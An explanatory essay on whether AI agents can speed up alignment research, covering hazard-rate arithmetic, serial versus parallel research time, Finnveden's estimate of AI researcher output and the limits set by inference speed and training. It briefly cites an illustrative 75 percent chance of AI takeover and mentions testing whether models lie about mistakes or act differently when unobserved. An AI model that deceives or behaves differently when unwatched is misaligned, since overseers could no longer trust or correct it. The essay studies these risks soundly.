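# Automated Alignment Research and the Time That AI Safety Needs

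## Hazard rates, safety knowledge and research time

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to research how to keep AI systems safe. In the narrow sense, alignment research is work on getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, but the term often also covers interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and safety testing. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes such research, runs it and evaluates the results with little human help. AI agents can also do capability research, which is work on making AI systems more capable.

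Interest in automating alignment research comes largely from the worry that safety findings accumulate slowly and developers may build very powerful systems before there are enough of them. If AI agents could do in a month what takes human researchers a year, a lab could use computing power to do safety research that it would otherwise have had no time for. The benefit would depend on how danger accumulates over time, how knowledge reduces it, and how much of the research process can be sped up.

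### From hazard to probability

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within that year, P, is slightly lower, about 11.3 percent, because this sort of catastrophe can happen only once. Dividing the year into very short intervals and multiplying together the chances of surviving each one gives e^(−H), the probability of surviving the whole year. Therefore P = 1 − e^(−H), and H = −ln(1 − P).

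H and P are nearly equal for small risks, but H exceeds P by more as the risk grows. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving that cumulative hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, a cut of only a third, whereas halving the hazard from a starting probability of 10 percent lowers it to very close to 5 percent. Unlike a probability, a hazard rate can exceed 1. At a rate of 1.2 a month, the chance of catastrophe within one month is about 70 percent.

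The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The example covers the takeoff period, in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group assumed, expressly for illustration, that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

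The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model of catastrophe around those numbers, and he points out that other estimates are lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent. In surveys of AI researchers, the median probability given for extreme outcomes is between 5 and 10 percent. As cumulative hazards, those are roughly 0.29 and 0.05 to 0.11. The comparison is loose because the time spans differ, but a reader who finds 75 percent absurd can substitute another number and do the same arithmetic.

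### Current spending against accumulated knowledge

Safety measures differ in how long they last. The AI Futures Project says that some safety work needs compute "at runtime", for instance to better monitor models in use, and that other work needs it in advance, to do the science. Monitoring protects only while it runs, however much a lab has already spent on it, whereas a method for detecting deception in a model remains available after the research that produced it ends.

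Economic models of catastrophe tend to treat protection as either a flow or a stock. In a flow model, protection depends only on what people spend at that moment. In a stock model, it comes from an accumulated body of safety knowledge, S, which research adds to. The rate at which S grows, dS/dt, is the output of safety research, and the hazard rate at every later date is multiplied by e^(−S). Knowledge is therefore measured in units such that adding ln 2, about 0.69, to S halves the hazard rate at every later date. Gan uses the same unit in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

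A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a danger arrives all at once at the end of the fourth year, with a cumulative hazard of 1.386 if nobody acts to reduce it. One lab spends one unit of money on safety in each of the four years. A second lab spends nothing for three years, becomes alarmed, and spends the same total of four units in the last year.

In the flow version, the hazard is multiplied by e^(−x), where x is spending in the year of danger. The steady lab, with x = 1, has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, while the late lab, with x = 4, has a 2.5 percent chance. The late lab's years of neglect did not raise its risk, and the steady lab wasted three quarters of its money.

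In the stock version, the result depends on how quickly spending produces knowledge. If a year's research output equals the year's spending, both labs reach S = 4 and face a 2.5 percent chance of catastrophe, so treating knowledge as a stock is not enough to rule out a late surge. If output is instead the square root of spending, each extra researcher hired in the same year adds less than the last. The steady lab still reaches 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, but the late lab reaches only √4 = 2 and faces a 17 percent chance. To catch up, it would have to spend 16 units in the final year, four times the steady lab's total. If the knowledge comes in four steps that each take a year and must be done in order, the late lab finishes only one step, whatever its budget.

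| How protection works | One unit a year for four years | Nothing for three years, then four units |
|---|---|---|
| Flow: only current spending counts | 40% | 2.5% |
| Stock: output equals spending | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Stock: output is the square root of spending | 2.5% | 17% |
| Stock: at most one step a year | 2.5% | 40% |

Gan's model behaves like the third row. He assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute (for example, what it learns from watching its deployed models) and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety research. A lab that raises that share from 5 to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, then learns only 2.74 times as fast. The square root is an assumption. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. How that effect changes with compute is no better known.

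The growth literature has used both treatments. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a flow. Society's spending over about ten years sets a one-time extinction risk at the end of that period, and money spent in the first year counts the same as money spent in the last. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) also uses a flow, in which the share of possible consumption that a planner gives up today determines today's hazard. Aschenbrenner's earlier paper of the same title (2019) combines the two treatments. Scientists build up a lasting stock of safety ideas, but the hazard at any date depends on the safety goods that workers produce with those ideas at that date.

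Treating safety as a stock means assuming that what researchers learn from today's models will still hold for much stronger ones. A technique that works on a weak model might fail on its successor. Gan allows for this in some versions of his model by letting knowledge lose value as capability rises, which makes early research worth less.

### Serial time and parallel work

The last two rows of the table are different obstacles. Parallel work is research that many workers can do at once, such as testing a thousand prompts on a model. More workers finish it sooner, though they may duplicate effort or get in each other's way. Serial time is the calendar time needed for research steps that must happen in order, as when the result of one experiment determines which experiment to run next. Extra workers don't shorten it unless they find a way to break up the sequence.

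Growth models usually account for crowding among researchers but not for the need to do some research steps in sequence. In Aschenbrenner's model, for example, the output of new safety ideas depends on the number of safety scientists raised to a power of at most one. With a power of one half, a hundred times as many scientists produce ideas ten times as fast. The model sets no upper limit on this rate, so enough scientists could make a century of progress in an afternoon.

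Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines a team trying to raise the productivity of a factory that makes robots. With today's tools, the team could not double productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers joined it. The engineers would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test many ideas side by side. But at any given moment, the available tools limit how much research effort a project can use.

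Trammell thinks AI research has the same problem. Training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more compute lets a lab run more experiments at once but doesn't shorten any of them. He writes about AI progress in general and does not discuss safety research separately. His point applies to safety research to the extent that it also consists of sequential steps. People disagree sharply about how sequential it is, and some think the conceptual core of alignment could take decades however many people work on it.

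Gan's work includes a version of the same limit. Even a lab that puts all its compute into safety can learn only so fast, so it needs a minimum amount of time to reach a given level of protection. Reordering the research or pausing everything else cannot reduce the time below this minimum.

### State risk and step risk

If safety research needs calendar time, whether slowing AI development helps depends on the kind of danger people face in the meantime. State risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, while step risk comes from moving from one situation to the next, however long the move takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It gives asteroids as an example of state risk because, without deflection, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

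For AI, state risk is the danger of having systems of a given capability in the world. The longer a model with bad intentions is in use, the more chances it has to act on them. Step risk arises each time developers build a more capable model without knowing how it will behave, and larger gains in capability bring more of it. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest case of step risk. Without data to settle the split, Gan's baseline gives the two equal weight.

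Consider a takeoff period in which nobody does any safety research and the cumulative hazard is 1.386, split equally between state risk and step risk. If the same capability gains took twice as long, the state risk would double to 1.386, the step risk would stay at 0.693, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 percent to 87.5 percent. If they took half as long, the probability would fall to about 65 percent. On these assumptions, delay is harmful because it increases exposure to state risk and has no offsetting benefit.

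Safety knowledge can make up for the risk that delay adds. For the slower path to be as safe as the original one, safety research would have to cut all of its hazard by a third, which requires a knowledge stock of S ≈ 0.41 from the start. Any knowledge beyond that makes the delay worthwhile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the extreme case, a pause in capability research, in which step risk stops while state risk continues at the frozen level of capability and shrinks as knowledge grows.

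Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same accounting. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level, so a general acceleration either lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged. They add that this holds only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together.

In their counterexample, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by an index of remaining danger, which falls with the inverse square of time regardless of technology. If technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative hazard over the whole future is 2, and civilization survives with a probability of about 14 percent. If technology grows with time to the power of 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. The danger index falls at the same pace in both cases,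 so the difference in survival comes entirely from how fast technology grows.

### Two speed-ups

Gan's baseline assumes that a lab that devotes a fixed share of its compute to safety adds to its safety knowledge at a constant rate per calendar month. Automated alignment researchers would break that assumption. The safety speed-up, c, is how many times faster safety knowledge grows per calendar month with AI researchers than without them. At c = 10, a lab gains a year's worth of safety knowledge in a little over five weeks. In the two-lab example, the late lab might then complete its four steps in the last year after all, if the agents can shorten each step rather than only run many similar steps in parallel.

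The capability speed-up, a, is how many times faster capability advances per calendar month than it would without AI researchers. There is little reason to expect a lab to speed up only one kind of research, since the same agents can work on either, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two anyway. Gan's baseline assumes that AI raises the speed of capability research tenfold over the takeoff period, for the same compute, while the productivity of safety research stays flat. This assumption matters because if a exceeds c, dangerous systems arrive sooner and less safety knowledge is ready for them, even though safety research is going faster than ever.

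The value of automated alignment research therefore depends on how far compute can replace serial time, and on whether it does so equally for safety and for capabilities.

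## Why some safety research takes years however many people do it

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory behind AI alignment, argued that alignment research lacks calendar time more than anything else. He was answering AI researchers who defend their work by saying it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. Soares thought most such work does more harm than good, because it uses up years for progress that a larger field could make later anyway.

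Soares explained this with a toy model in which aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. The chains can run side by side, but the steps within each one must happen in order, so each chain takes at least 25 years however many people work on it. Soares made up these numbers for illustration and says his real view is more complicated. Nobody has measured how many such chains alignment research contains or how long they are.

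### The 25-year minimum

Ten researchers would need 100 years to finish everything in Soares's model. Four of them could each complete a 25-year chain and then 15 of the five-year pieces, while the other six did 20 pieces each. Forty researchers would need 25 years, with four people on the chains and 36 doing five pieces each. Adding more people wouldn't shorten this, because the chains would still take 25 years. Two hundred researchers would finish all the five-year pieces in five years, but the four working on the chains would need another 20 years, during which the rest would have nothing to do.

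Computer scientists use the same reasoning to predict how much faster a program will run on many processors. Westrick (2025), in *Lecture 2 Notes*, sets out the rule for a course on parallel computing. If W is the total amount of work, N the number of workers and L the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, then the finishing time T satisfies

T ≥ max(W/N, L).

The time can't be shorter than W/N, because N workers can't finish W work any sooner, and it can't be shorter than L, because the steps in the longest chain must be done one after another. The largest possible speed-up over a single worker is therefore W/L, which in Soares's model is 1,000/25 = 40.

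Westrick also gives an upper limit on T of W/N + L, which holds if no worker sits idle while a task is ready to start. This limit is never more than twice the best possible time. For a research field, the gap between the two limits can come from doing tasks in the wrong order. If 40 researchers all start on the five-year pieces, nobody is free to begin the chains until year 20, and the field finishes in year 45 instead of year 25.

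| Researchers | Total work divided by researchers | Longest chain | Shortest finishing time | Finishing time if the five-year pieces come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 25 years | 100 years | 115 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years | 45 years |
| 200 | 5 years | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| Unlimited | Almost none | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |

Suppose that AGI is 26 years away. A field that starts all four chains today finishes with a year to spare. If research brings AGI forward by two years, every chain is still a year from completion when AGI arrives. Soares calls this a death sentence, and it would remain one even if the same research also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work, though someone who counted only person-years would think the research well worth the two lost years.

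Some AI researchers expect alignment to become much easier just before AGI, when there will be real systems to study and far more money and talent for studying them. Soares doubts that this will happen and argues that it wouldn't be enough even if it did. In the model, a field that grew to 184 people with five years left could finish all the parallel work but only a fifth of each chain.

These results are so stark partly because an unfinished chain has no value in the model. In Gan's hazard model, every addition to safety knowledge lowers the hazard, so 24 years of progress could be nearly as valuable as 25. The two years matter as much as Soares says only if most of the benefit comes at the end, when the last piece of a theory makes the rest usable.

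### Duplicated effort

Economists have a different account of why adding researchers brings disappointing returns. It goes back to the economist Charles Jones, whose recent model of spending on AI risk appeared above. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that evidence from industrialized economies contradicts the "scale effects" in many growth models of the time, in which a larger research effort makes growth permanently faster. He proposed a modified model that fits the evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a model of this kind to AI research and writes it as

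dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The duplication exponent, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well research effort adds up when people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but has a smaller effect if λ is lower, because researchers repeat some of each other's work.

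*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75 as the exponent on research effort. At that value, a hundred times as much effort would make progress about 32 times as fast (100^0.75 ≈ 32), and making progress ten times as fast would take about 21.5 times as much effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 0.75 is an assumption taken from earlier work on economic growth, and estimates vary widely. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates, many of them based on patents, that range from about 0.1 to 0.85. A hundredfold increase in research makes progress 1.6 times as fast if the value is 0.1, and 50 times as fast if it is 0.85.

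Some of the apparent duplication may instead reflect a fall in researchers' average ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that this fall accounts for about half of the effect. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so a growing profession has to recruit less able people. Copies of an AI system would not get worse as their number grew, which suggests a λ closer to 1 for AI researchers.

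Estimates of the returns to research are imprecise even for software, though better data would help. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives these returns as a single figure that combines the effects of duplicated work and of ideas getting harder to find. The estimate is 0.825 for computer chess, which has the best data. For SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, the 90 percent interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9. Nobody has a comparable estimate for alignment research.

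Like the crowding in Aschenbrenner's model, duplication increases the effort that research takes but sets no minimum time. At λ = 0.75, a field with about 73 times as much research effort would do 25 years of work in one year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also identifies the lack of a minimum time as a weakness of growth models of AI research.

A field can have both problems at once. Suppose the 900 person-years in Soares's model are subject to duplication with λ = 0.75, so that N people do only as much as N^0.75 people would without duplication. Finishing that work in 25 years would then take about 119 researchers instead of 36. A rich enough funder could pay for them, but the chains would still take 25 years.

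It also helps to treat λ as changing with the size of the field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that economists often treat λ as a constant, but does not do so itself. In Soares's original model, without duplication, λ is 1 until the field has 40 researchers and 0 after that, so an economist who estimated it while the field was smaller would find no sign of the limit. Alignment research has been a small field for most of its history, so its record may be a poor guide to what a field a thousand times larger could do.

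### Finding concepts and observing models

Soares considers alignment work easier to do in parallel the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave. His clearest example is "AI psychologizing", his term for studying how a particular AI system thinks, with the help of tools for looking inside it. One team can test whether a model lies about its mistakes while another tests how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching, and neither has to wait for the other's results. He can imagine that, if this approach succeeded, it would take up most of the person-years spent on alignment.

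In his view, the most serial work is finding the right concepts for minds and for optimization, the process by which a system steers toward a goal. He thinks researchers may need to do a lot of this work before they can reliably direct a powerful AI system toward a task they choose.

Soares calls this research serial because of a pattern he sees in the history of science. A field often grows up around concepts that are slightly wrong. Researchers have to develop those concepts quite far before anyone can see what is confused about them, and the people who developed them often can't let them go. A younger generation learns the flawed version, understands it well enough to see the remaining problems, and finds another way to look at the subject. His examples are mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he thinks a field of any size would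 struggle to complete them in five years. By that standard, he considers the 25 years in his toy model optimistic.

He also points to general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry. He thinks each required one person to spend years rebuilding the relevant concepts. That work seems hard to divide among a hundred people. The years of study before such work are also serial time, and they may be increasing. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors produced their major innovations rose by six years.

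Tadepalli has a related objection to the economists' formula. The formula combines all research effort into a single number, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Where extra people can't replace an expert, a field needs particular people for particular steps, and their hours are limited.

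One objection is that nearly all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial. Engineering seems much more parallel, since technology has advanced very fast in wartime, when governments could put thousands of people on a problem. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years. But physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, before the project began, and the engineers knew roughly what they had to build. People who agree with Soares reply that alignment has not reached that stage. They expect that many engineers could help with the rest once someone has worked out how to approach the problem in principle.

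The strength of this reply depends on whether alignment still needs a discovery comparable to fission. Much of today's safety research involves training and testing models, which looks more like engineering than the search for a new theory. Soares would say that such work can be done in parallel but isn't enough. Interpretability is harder to classify. Somebody has to find a good way to interpret a type of neural network before hundreds of people can apply it, so the field may alternate between short serial stretches and long parallel ones.

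### How long the chains really are

Conceptual work may also be less serial than its history suggests. Nobody knows in advance which approach is right, although Soares's model assumes that researchers know which chains they have to complete. A good part of the time a science spends on its foundations goes into approaches that fail.

Suppose a field has ten candidate approaches, each takes five years to test, and only one works. Testing them one at a time in random order takes 27.5 years on average to find the one that works. Ten teams working at once find it in five. A historian might mistake 25 years of testing approaches in an unlucky order for 25 years of steps that each depended on the last, when only five years of work had to happen in sequence. The Manhattan Project funded several methods of making bomb fuel at the same time because it didn't know which would succeed.

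Trying many approaches in parallel still takes at least as long as the successful approach takes. It also helps less if researchers only think of the right approach after seeing how an earlier one failed, which is roughly how Soares sees the history of physics. AI systems have recently proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades, but those conjectures were already stated precisely, so the proofs are weaker evidence about how quickly anyone can find a new concept.

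Another objection is that safety may not need a complete theory. People built bridges long before they had a science of materials, and practical alignment methods might be good enough for AI systems up to a certain level of capability. Developers could then use those systems to help extend the methods to the next level, and repeat the process as long as the methods for each level are ready before AI systems reach it. On this view, the 25-year chains might exist, but a good outcome might not depend on completing them.

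Soares and his colleagues don't think they are asking for perfection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has written that he would accept a powerful and useful AGI that had a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current techniques fall short of even that. The disagreement is mostly about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If they do, extensive parallel testing on today's models is useful. If AI systems change fundamentally as they become more capable, researchers need to understand why a method works before they can trust it on the next system, which requires theory.

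The dispute is older than Soares's model. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that "friendly AI" (FAI), his term then for safe and beneficial AI, depends on "total serial research depth". He thought unsafe AI would be easier to build from many separate pieces than friendly AI, and would benefit more from computing power. Slower economic growth might therefore help, because it would give safety researchers more years.

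In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky gave odds of between two to one and four to one that safety has insight-heavy problems that are harder to parallelize than the work of building unsafe AI. One critic thought no step in his overall argument had more than an even chance of being right, and gave all of them together less than 1 percent. Another commenter pointed out that scientific institutions such as peer review already let people divide up work that looks serial, and that this had helped mathematicians explore some new areas quite quickly. If so, an extra researcher would be only slightly less useful than in a fully parallel field. These are all considered guesses, and there is still little better evidence.

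*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, considers a richer economy with the same number of people, in which each person gets more done in a lifetime. A single researcher can then do work in sequence that several people would once have shared, without handing it over to someone who has to learn it from scratch. Such growth should help serial research the most. It in effect gives researchers more working time before the deadline, unless it speeds up everything except their ability to think.

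In Soares's model, the equivalent is to make each researcher faster instead of hiring more. If everyone worked twice as fast, a 25-year chain would take 12.5 years, and losing two years before AGI would no longer be fatal. This shortens only the part of a chain that consists of the researchers' own thinking and labor. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that some experiments have to run one after another, and that others, such as drug trials on people, are hard to speed up. AI agents could shorten a chain in the same way by reading, reasoning and writing code many times faster than people do, but they would still have to wait for the experiments.

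## How compute buys faster sequential research, and what stays slow

A lab with plenty of chips can run more AI researchers, run each one faster, keep them working day and night, or have many of them attempt the same problem. Each option affects a chain of dependent steps differently.

Running more copies of an AI speeds up parallel work but doesn't shorten the chain of sequential steps, just as adding people doesn't in Soares's model. Faster copies do shorten the chain. Working around the clock also shortens it, because a step that takes a person three eight-hour days takes a machine of equal speed one day.

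Making more attempts at each step mostly widens the search. As with the ten candidate approaches above, trying several ideas at once saves the time otherwise lost to failures, but the step still takes as long as the attempt that succeeds. Extra attempts help less if they repeat the same mistakes, as may well happen with copies of one model, and they don't help at all if nobody can tell which attempt worked.

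### Finnveden's calculation

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much alignment research a leading group of developers could do in a limited time. In his scenario, the group is cautious and some months ahead of its rivals. Once further progress becomes too dangerous, it stops capability research and uses that time to have its AI systems work on alignment.

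Language models write one token at a time, a token being a piece of text that is on average slightly shorter than a word. Finnveden assumed that 100 tokens would bring as much alignment progress as one second of a human researcher's time. He divided them into ten parallel streams of ten tokens each, so only ten tokens had to come one after another. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Each stream produces 50 tokens a second. At ten sequential tokens per researcher-second, an AI researcher does five seconds of human work every second.
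2. People work about 8 hours a day and chips work 24, which triples the figure. An AI researcher therefore does 15 months of human work in a month.
3. On the chips that trained it, the model can produce about 23 million tokens a second in total. At 100 tokens per researcher-second, that is 230,000 seconds of human work every second.
4. Dividing 230,000 by 15 gives about 15,000 AI researchers working in parallel.

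Each month of the group's lead would thus buy the work of 15,000 people for 15 months.

The last step undercounts the researchers because it divides 230,000 by 15. The speedup of 15 includes the gain from working at night, but 230,000 is a rate per second and doesn't include that gain. Finnveden should have divided by 5, which gives 46,000 researchers. Counting the streams gives the same answer, since 23 million tokens a second is enough for 460,000 streams and each researcher uses ten. The correction triples the amount of parallel work but leaves each researcher's speedup at 15.

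Finnveden's comparison also favors the humans by assuming they work eight hours every day, including weekends. Compared with humans on a 40-hour week, AI researchers would gain a factor of 4.2 from working all the time, instead of 3, and the 15 would become 21.

He then considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute in a third of the time. The lab would have about 100 times as many copies, or 1.5 million researchers by his count, each still doing 15 months of work in a month. If a 25-year chain consisted only of thinking, it would take 20 months with either 15,000 or 1.5 million researchers.

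Finnveden says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. He also warns that AI systems have different strengths from people, so some research tasks will be much harder to automate than others.

### The calculation at 2026 speeds

Finnveden's guess about speed has held up well for ordinary service. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Vercel, which routes requests to AI models, lists a speed of 47 tokens a second for that OpenAI model. At that speed, and with his other assumptions, an AI researcher would do 14 months of work in a month, almost exactly what he calculated.

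Customers can now also buy much higher speeds. Astra Ultrafast generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard version, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, by Harris (2026) of the chipmaker NVIDIA. That would be about 376 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras chips, which is up to 14 times its standard speed. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary on that model, puts the fast mode of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at about 150.

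The table repeats the calculation at these speeds, first with Finnveden's ten sequential tokens per researcher-second and then with 100.

| Model and mode | Tokens per second | Months of work per month, at 10 sequential tokens | Months of work per month, at 100 sequential tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's assumption (2023) | 50 | 15 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.8, fast | About 150 | 45 | 4.5 |
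| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Up to 376 | 113 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 225 | 23 |

Nobody has measured how many sequential tokens replace a second of a researcher's time, and the speedup depends heavily on that number. If it is 100, standard Astra would think at about half the speed of a person and would do slightly more thinking overall only because it never stops. If it is ten, the fastest services would do a decade or more of a researcher's thinking in about a month.

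Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that on a set of coding tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored two points higher. Astra also used a fifth as many as Claude Opus 5 for about the same score. If Astra needs ten sequential tokens per researcher-second and the same ratio holds for research, Sol needs 30. Sol then does 75 months of work instead of 225, fewer than Astra's 113, even though Sol writes twice as fast. This adjustment is rough because the benchmark counts all tokens, and only sequential ones slow a chain down.

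The number of parallel researchers is harder to update because labs don't publish their total capacity, but prices give some idea of the cost. OpenAI's pricing page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists output at $50 per million tokens. At 100 tokens per second of a researcher's work, a month of human work costs about $4,300, excluding input charges. Running Finnveden's 15,000 researchers at Astra's standard speed would cost a little over $900 million a month, and running 46,000 would cost about $2.8 billion. A lab using its own model would pay less than the list price.

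### Why fast copies cost more

OpenAI charges twice the standard price for Astra's Fast mode and half the standard price for its slower Batch and Flex modes. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, GPT-5.6 Sol can run up to 2.5 times as fast for a higher price. *Fast Mode* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that the company's Opus model ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, with no change to the model itself.

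A copy that runs 2.5 times as fast also uses 2.5 times as many tokens an hour. At six times the price per token, it costs 15 times as much to run. A budget that pays for 1,500 ordinary copies therefore pays for only 100 fast ones, which together do as much work as 250 ordinary ones. That would be a terrible bargain for testing thousands of prompts, but it could be a very good one for a chain of steps that only a few researchers can work on at a time.

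The price difference has a physical cause, which Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, analyzes in detail. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, from its memory and then do arithmetic with them. It can read them once and use them for a whole batch of requests from different users. On a single chip, the time per token is

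max(pN/B, 2Nb/C).

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, B the chip's memory read speed, b the number of requests in the batch, and C the chip's arithmetic speed. As long as reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic, the provider can add requests to the batch without slowing any of them down, so each request costs less.

At its theoretical top speeds, NVIDIA's H100 chip takes about 21 milliseconds to read a model's 70 billion one-byte parameters. It has to read them all for each token a user receives, so no user can get more than about 47 tokens a second. The chip can serve about 300 users at once at that speed. Serving fewer would raise the cost per token without making the model any faster.

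To run the model faster, the provider has to divide it among several chips, so that each reads only a part. The chips must then combine their results several times in each of the model's layers, or stages of processing. Each exchange takes microseconds, and takes longer with more chips, so beyond a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower. In a simple version of Erdil's model, a 70-billion-parameter language model with two-byte parameters reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. The chips also exchange more data when the batch is larger, so fast service often requires smaller batches, with fewer users to share the cost of the chips.

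In Erdil's full model, the cost of extra speed can rise quickly. A sensible arrangement for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, uses 8 chips to serve 58 requests at once, giving each user 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens. The fastest possible arrangement uses 48 chips for a single request and reaches 122 tokens a second. At Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that comes to about $219 per million tokens, roughly 170 times the cost for twice the speed. Few customers would want to go that far, and arrangements between these two offer better value.

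Larger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. If alignment research needs the largest models, it may have to rely on the slowest ones.

Providers can raise speed at little extra cost. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while raising the cost per token by about 12 percent. AI models are already doing some of the research that makes them faster. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to design and run hundreds of experiments to improve the small model that makes guesses for it.

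### Experiments, training runs and waiting for chips

Faster token generation shortens only the part of a task that a model spends generating tokens. As Harris points out, the saving matters most when it recurs throughout a task, as when an agent writes code, runs a tool, checks the result and decides what to do next. A faster model can finish the task much sooner if the tool takes a second to run, but if the tool is a training run that takes a week, cutting the thinking between runs from an hour to a few minutes makes almost no difference.

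Researchers at OpenAI commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company says Ultrafast is shortening this cycle so that several rounds fit into a working day. Thirty rounds that each depend on the one before would take six working weeks at one round a day, and two weeks at three rounds a day. However, OpenAI sells Ultrafast and gives no timings to support its claim.

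Some safety experiments should speed up about as much as thinking does, because most of the time they take is spent waiting for a model to write. A researcher who wants to know how an agent behaves during a long task has to let it do the task. A task that takes 100,000 tokens lasts about 35 minutes at 47 tokens a second and less than five minutes at 376.

Training a model is harder to speed up. Training proceeds in steps, each of which processes a batch of text and then adjusts the parameters, and every step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Within a step, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, first forward and then backward. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out the shortest possible training time with an unlimited number of chips:

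minimum time = 80 · N · L · t / b.

N is again the number of parameters, but b is now the number of tokens in a batch. L is the number of blocks of layers, and t is the shortest time, including communication between chips, that one matrix multiplication (the basic operation of training) can take. The 80 is 4 × 20, because each step needs four multiplications per block and a common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter.

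Training a model with a trillion parameters and 100 blocks takes 5 million steps of 3.6 milliseconds each, if the batch size is 4 million tokens and t is 9 microseconds. That adds up to five hours, and more chips couldn't shorten it. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little benefit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better hardware might cut t by a factor of ten.

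Labs run out of chips long before they reach this limit. Training the trillion-parameter model in 90 days would take about 15,000 H100s running constantly at their theoretical top speed. Training it in five hours would take about 6.7 million at that speed, and even more in practice, because chips that exchange data this often are idle much of the time.

Finnveden's plan also leaves no chips for experiments, because it runs AI researchers on all the chips that trained the model. A real lab would have to divide its chips between researchers and experiments, and researchers who think 15 times as fast could soon have far more experiments to run than the lab has chips for.

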